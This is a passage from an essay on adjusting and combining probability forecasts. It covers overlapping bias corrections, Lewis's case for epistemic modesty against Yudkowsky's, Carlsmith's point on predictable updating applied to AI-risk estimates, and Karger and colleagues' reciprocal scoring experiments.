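Corrections should be added together when they address separate causes of error. If a question inflates everyone's answers, including outsiders', that bias is separate from any caused by who joined the community, so it needs its own correction. But a correction based on a measured record, such as the uplift for road costs, usually needs no further correction, because the record already includes the effects of every cause.

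Averaging forecasts that people have already moved towards one another causes the same error, as it did for Ann and Bob. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) gives an example in which Adam's first estimate is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. Beatrice hears Adam's number, averages it with her own and reports 60%. Charlie then averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, which gives 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of the three first estimates because Charlie has given half the weight to Adam's, a third to his own and a sixth to Beatrice's.

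In a longer chain, the people who speak first can have too much influence. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person announces a mix of her own guess and the average of the announcements so far. The more people deferred to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If 100 people give their own guess and the average equal weight, the first person's guess makes up 11% of the final average instead of 1%, and the final average is only about as accurate as that of 42 people who don't defer.

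### How much should she defer?

Lewis nevertheless thinks that people should defer much more than they do. In his view, a forecaster's own opinion should count no more than that of anyone else who is equally well placed to judge. Suppose that, after telling each other all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over thousands of similar trees he would make smaller errors than someone who always sided with one of them. Adam knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, so he should say 60% too. If he objects that the leaves look very convincing to him, he counts them twice, because they are already part of his 80%.

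If nine equally qualified people give an average of 5%, this rule would lower the forecaster's 40% to (40 + 9 × 5) / 10, or 8.5%. If she instead gave her own opinion as much weight as the other nine combined, she would say 22.5%. Lewis would have her move even further towards people who know more than she does. He compares this to ignoring a sundial after checking an atomic clock.

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a much more independent attitude in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when someone should expect to do unusually well. He argues that experts and institutions can persist in an error when nobody who could correct it would gain by doing so. An outsider who understands these incentives can then know better than they do. His examples include central banking and medical treatment. He also rejects the idea that people should doubt themselves because someone who was badly mistaken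 would feel just as sure, since people who are awake don't have to doubt it just because a dreamer can believe he is awake too.

Yudkowsky adds that visible credentials are a poor guide to who is right in a particular case. He once disagreed with Anna Salamon about how to develop a class on clear thinking. By his account, anyone judging by track record would have backed him, but she was right. One reader replied that neither of them was an expert, and that a modest person would have asked an experienced teacher.

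Lewis's best answer to Yudkowsky is to ask the dissenter, "How are you better?" Showing that economists are ideologically biased isn't enough, because an amateur may share their bias and know less economics. Lewis also doubts that anyone can reliably pick the cases where the experts are wrong. His impression is that the best contrarians he knows of are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not, though he offers no count of their hits and misses. When one of them attacks a consensus, he thinks other people should become less sure of it without adopting the contrarian's view.

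The best objection to Lewis is that nobody can decide whom to defer to without studying the subject. He raises this problem himself with an example from the early 1940s. Experts on explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have disagreed. Choosing the physicists requires knowing that the question is about physics. Lewis concedes that making such choices starts to look like investigating the question itself, but he suggests shortcuts, such as finding out whether the two groups had talked and which had persuaded the other. He also admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject his view, so a consistently modest person might have to give it up. He can avoid this only by exempting modesty itself from the rule of deferring, which he calls inelegant.

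Lewis seems right about most everyday questions, where the experts are easy to identify and the amateur has no special advantage. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the answer depends largely on whom the forecaster counts as a peer. The two camps that debated AI risk in 2023 ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. Someone who considered both camps her peers would get 10% by averaging the two medians and 1.7% by averaging their log-odds. Lewis advises having little confidence in any answer when the experts are this divided.

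His argument also assumes that people's errors are largely independent, which is doubtful in a field whose members trust the same kind of argument. The forecaster can still accept his central point that her estimate deserves no extra weight for being hers. If she moves towards outsiders' estimates, she shouldn't then lower her number again to correct for self-selection in her own community. She has already lowered it by moving towards them, and their estimates are lower than hers partly because of that self-selection.

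### Correcting only the unwelcome numbers

People readily see bias in others and deny it in themselves, and they often start looking for bias because someone disagrees with them. A forecaster who finds a 40% forecast alarming may therefore look for reasons to doubt it, when she would have accepted 4% without question.

Correcting only the forecasts one dislikes can create a bias even if every correction looks reasonable. Suppose a forecaster's forecasts are unbiased, and the half she dislikes are no less accurate than the rest. If she halves the odds of only those, she lowers her log-odds by 0.35 on average, which makes her odds about 30% too low. Someone who wants to justify his alarm can make the opposite mistake. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) recalls a man who was worried about AI and said he would accept empirical arguments for concern but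 only theoretical ones for comfort.

She can guard against this by choosing her corrections before she calculates the first estimate. If it is too late for that, she can ask whether she would have made the same correction to a number she liked. Worried people would be just as likely to enter her field if her first estimate were 4%, so if she would ignore that fact then, she needs a reason for using it to lower the 40%.

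### Revisions she can already foresee

Carlsmith explains that a forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of all the estimates she might hold next year, weighted by their probabilities. If that average is lower than her current estimate, she should lower her estimate now. She doesn't need to change it just because it will probably fall.

His main example, from 2023, concerns GPT-6, which was then years away. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. She will probably become more worried later, but 42% needs no correction, because the likely rise of 8 points is balanced by the unlikely fall of 32.

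The forecaster at 40% should correct her forecast if her possible revisions, weighted by their probability, don't average to zero. Suppose a new review of the evidence will appear next year, and she thinks it is equally likely to lower her forecast to 20% or leave it at 40%. The average is 30%, so she should forecast 30% now.

Balancing also limits how likely an estimate is to rise by a given amount. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can't be more than 1/x. If someone says 5% today but gives herself a 60% chance of later saying 10%, her future estimates already average at least 6%. The same limit applies to a sceptic who is waiting for a particular sign. If he would raise his estimate to 1% after a leading journal published the case for AI risk, and he gives publication a 10% chance, he can't consistently say less than 0.1% now.

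Carlsmith applied this to himself. In 2021 he had put the risk of catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these numbers imply that he would put the risk at only about 8% if such AI were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more worried, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

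This works only if the forecaster trusts her future judgement more than her present one. A nervous flyer knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more evidence, but he says whether to do so is a judgement call. He also warns against staying close to an old estimate just to look consistent, since the old estimate may have been wrong.

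A reader of his essay pointed out that forecasters can use the same mathematics to detect noise. If a forecaster is consistent, the chance that her forecast will move from 20% to 30% is at most two-thirds, and the chance that it will then move back is at most seven-eighths. The chance of ten such round trips is therefore less than half a percent. If a forecast keeps moving up and down like this, the changes are probably noise, and the forecaster would do better to average the numbers.

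### A procedure

Most of these errors are easier to avoid if the forecaster writes her corrections down. She begins by recording her first estimate, with the date, before she asks anyone else for theirs. She should also note whether she has already lowered it because it seemed alarming, since otherwise she may lower it again for the same reason.

Next, she lists each correction with its direction, size, evidence and likely cause. The table shows what her list might look like for the 40% forecast. Each size is a factor that multiplies the odds, and the values are only examples.

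| Reason | Change to the odds | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own short-range forecasts ran high | × 0.5 | Sixty resolved questions | Alarming arguments persuade her too easily |
| Her field attracts worried people | × 0.43 | Interviews with people who left | The same |
| Earlier alarms failed | × 0.67 | An incomplete list | Mostly the same |
| She gives a higher answer when asked for a year | × 1.44 | Her answers to both forms | The wording |

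If she applies all four corrections, the forecast falls to 12%. But the first three have largely the same cause, so she should keep only the one with the best evidence, which here is her own record, and drop the other two. With that and the correction for wording, her estimate is 32%. To check whether two reasons for a correction share a cause, she can imagine learning that the first was mistaken and ask whether the second would still justify a change.

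She then leaves out each remaining correction in turn. The result is 25% without the correction for wording and 49% without the one for her record. She should publish this range along with the 32%, because readers can't tell from the 32% alone that it depends so heavily on sixty short-range questions.

When she pools her forecast with other people's, she should give them the first estimate, as Lewis recommends too. Keeping both numbers also addresses the objection that if everyone deferred, nobody would discover anything new. Lewis cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks governments should follow his profession's consensus.

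Finally, she scores both numbers when the outcomes are known. On short-range questions, this shows whether her corrections help, but only after many outcomes. If she keeps saying 40%, corrects it to 25%, and 25% is right, she needs about 130 independent outcomes before the corrected forecasts score better by two standard errors. She can also score versions that each leave out one correction, to find out which corrections are worth keeping.

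### Scoring forecasts that will not resolve in time

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 soon enough to reward the person who made it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and paying each person according to how closely they predict another group's median forecast.

In one example of this incentive, three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious work and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize if their answers match. All three could win by answering zero. But if two of them know that the third always does the work, they can match her only by doing it too. The method therefore depends on forecasters believing that the others are careful and honest.

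Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, such as covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and offered five $100 prizes in each. One group competed to come closest to the outcomes, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers drew the third group's winners by lot. In the table, lower scores are better, and zero is the third group's average.

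| Group | People | Central forecasts, median score | Whole ranges, median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for matching the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Winners drawn by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts did as well on central forecasts as people who predicted the outcomes, and slightly worse on whole ranges. Both groups clearly beat the group with no reason to be accurate. This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence about long-range questions, because anyone forecasting the weather or the oil price a few weeks ahead can look up figures that everyone else will use too.

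In a second study, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated in August 2020 how many American deaths from covid-19 various policies would prevent. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Their agreement didn't make their forecasts of total deaths accurate. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the official counts were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. They also considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. (Karger and colleagues suggest that those orders were less strict than the one in their question.)

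Reciprocal scoring can't correct a bias that everyone shares. If a forecaster thinks the others are too optimistic, she earns more by copying their optimism than by reporting her own view. In a survey after the second study, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only 15%. Karger and colleagues propose choosing forecasters with good records to reduce the problem. They also recommend large teams, so that people don't ignore evidence that others may not have seen. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.

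Large teams don't help if everyone starts from the same well-known number. The mathematical model behind the method assumes that forecasters have no shared starting point, in which case each does best by reporting her own conclusion. Suppose instead that they all start from the same anchor, and that each would honestly give her own evidence a weight of w. The same model then implies that she will give it a weight of only

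α × w / (α + π × (1 − w))

where α is how much she cares about being right and π is how much she cares about matching the others. If a forecaster whose own evidence points to 40% shares an anchor of 5% with the others and gives the two equal weight, her honest answer is 16%. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she will report 11%. If she cares only about the prize, she will report 5%, and so will everyone else.

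In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method for long-range scenarios, and for judging which explanations are insightful and which measures would most reduce a risk. Organisers who use it to forecast a catastrophe by 2100 could ask each person for her first estimate before telling her about the prize, then ask her to predict the other group's median. The difference between the two answers would show how far she had moved towards what she expected others to say.
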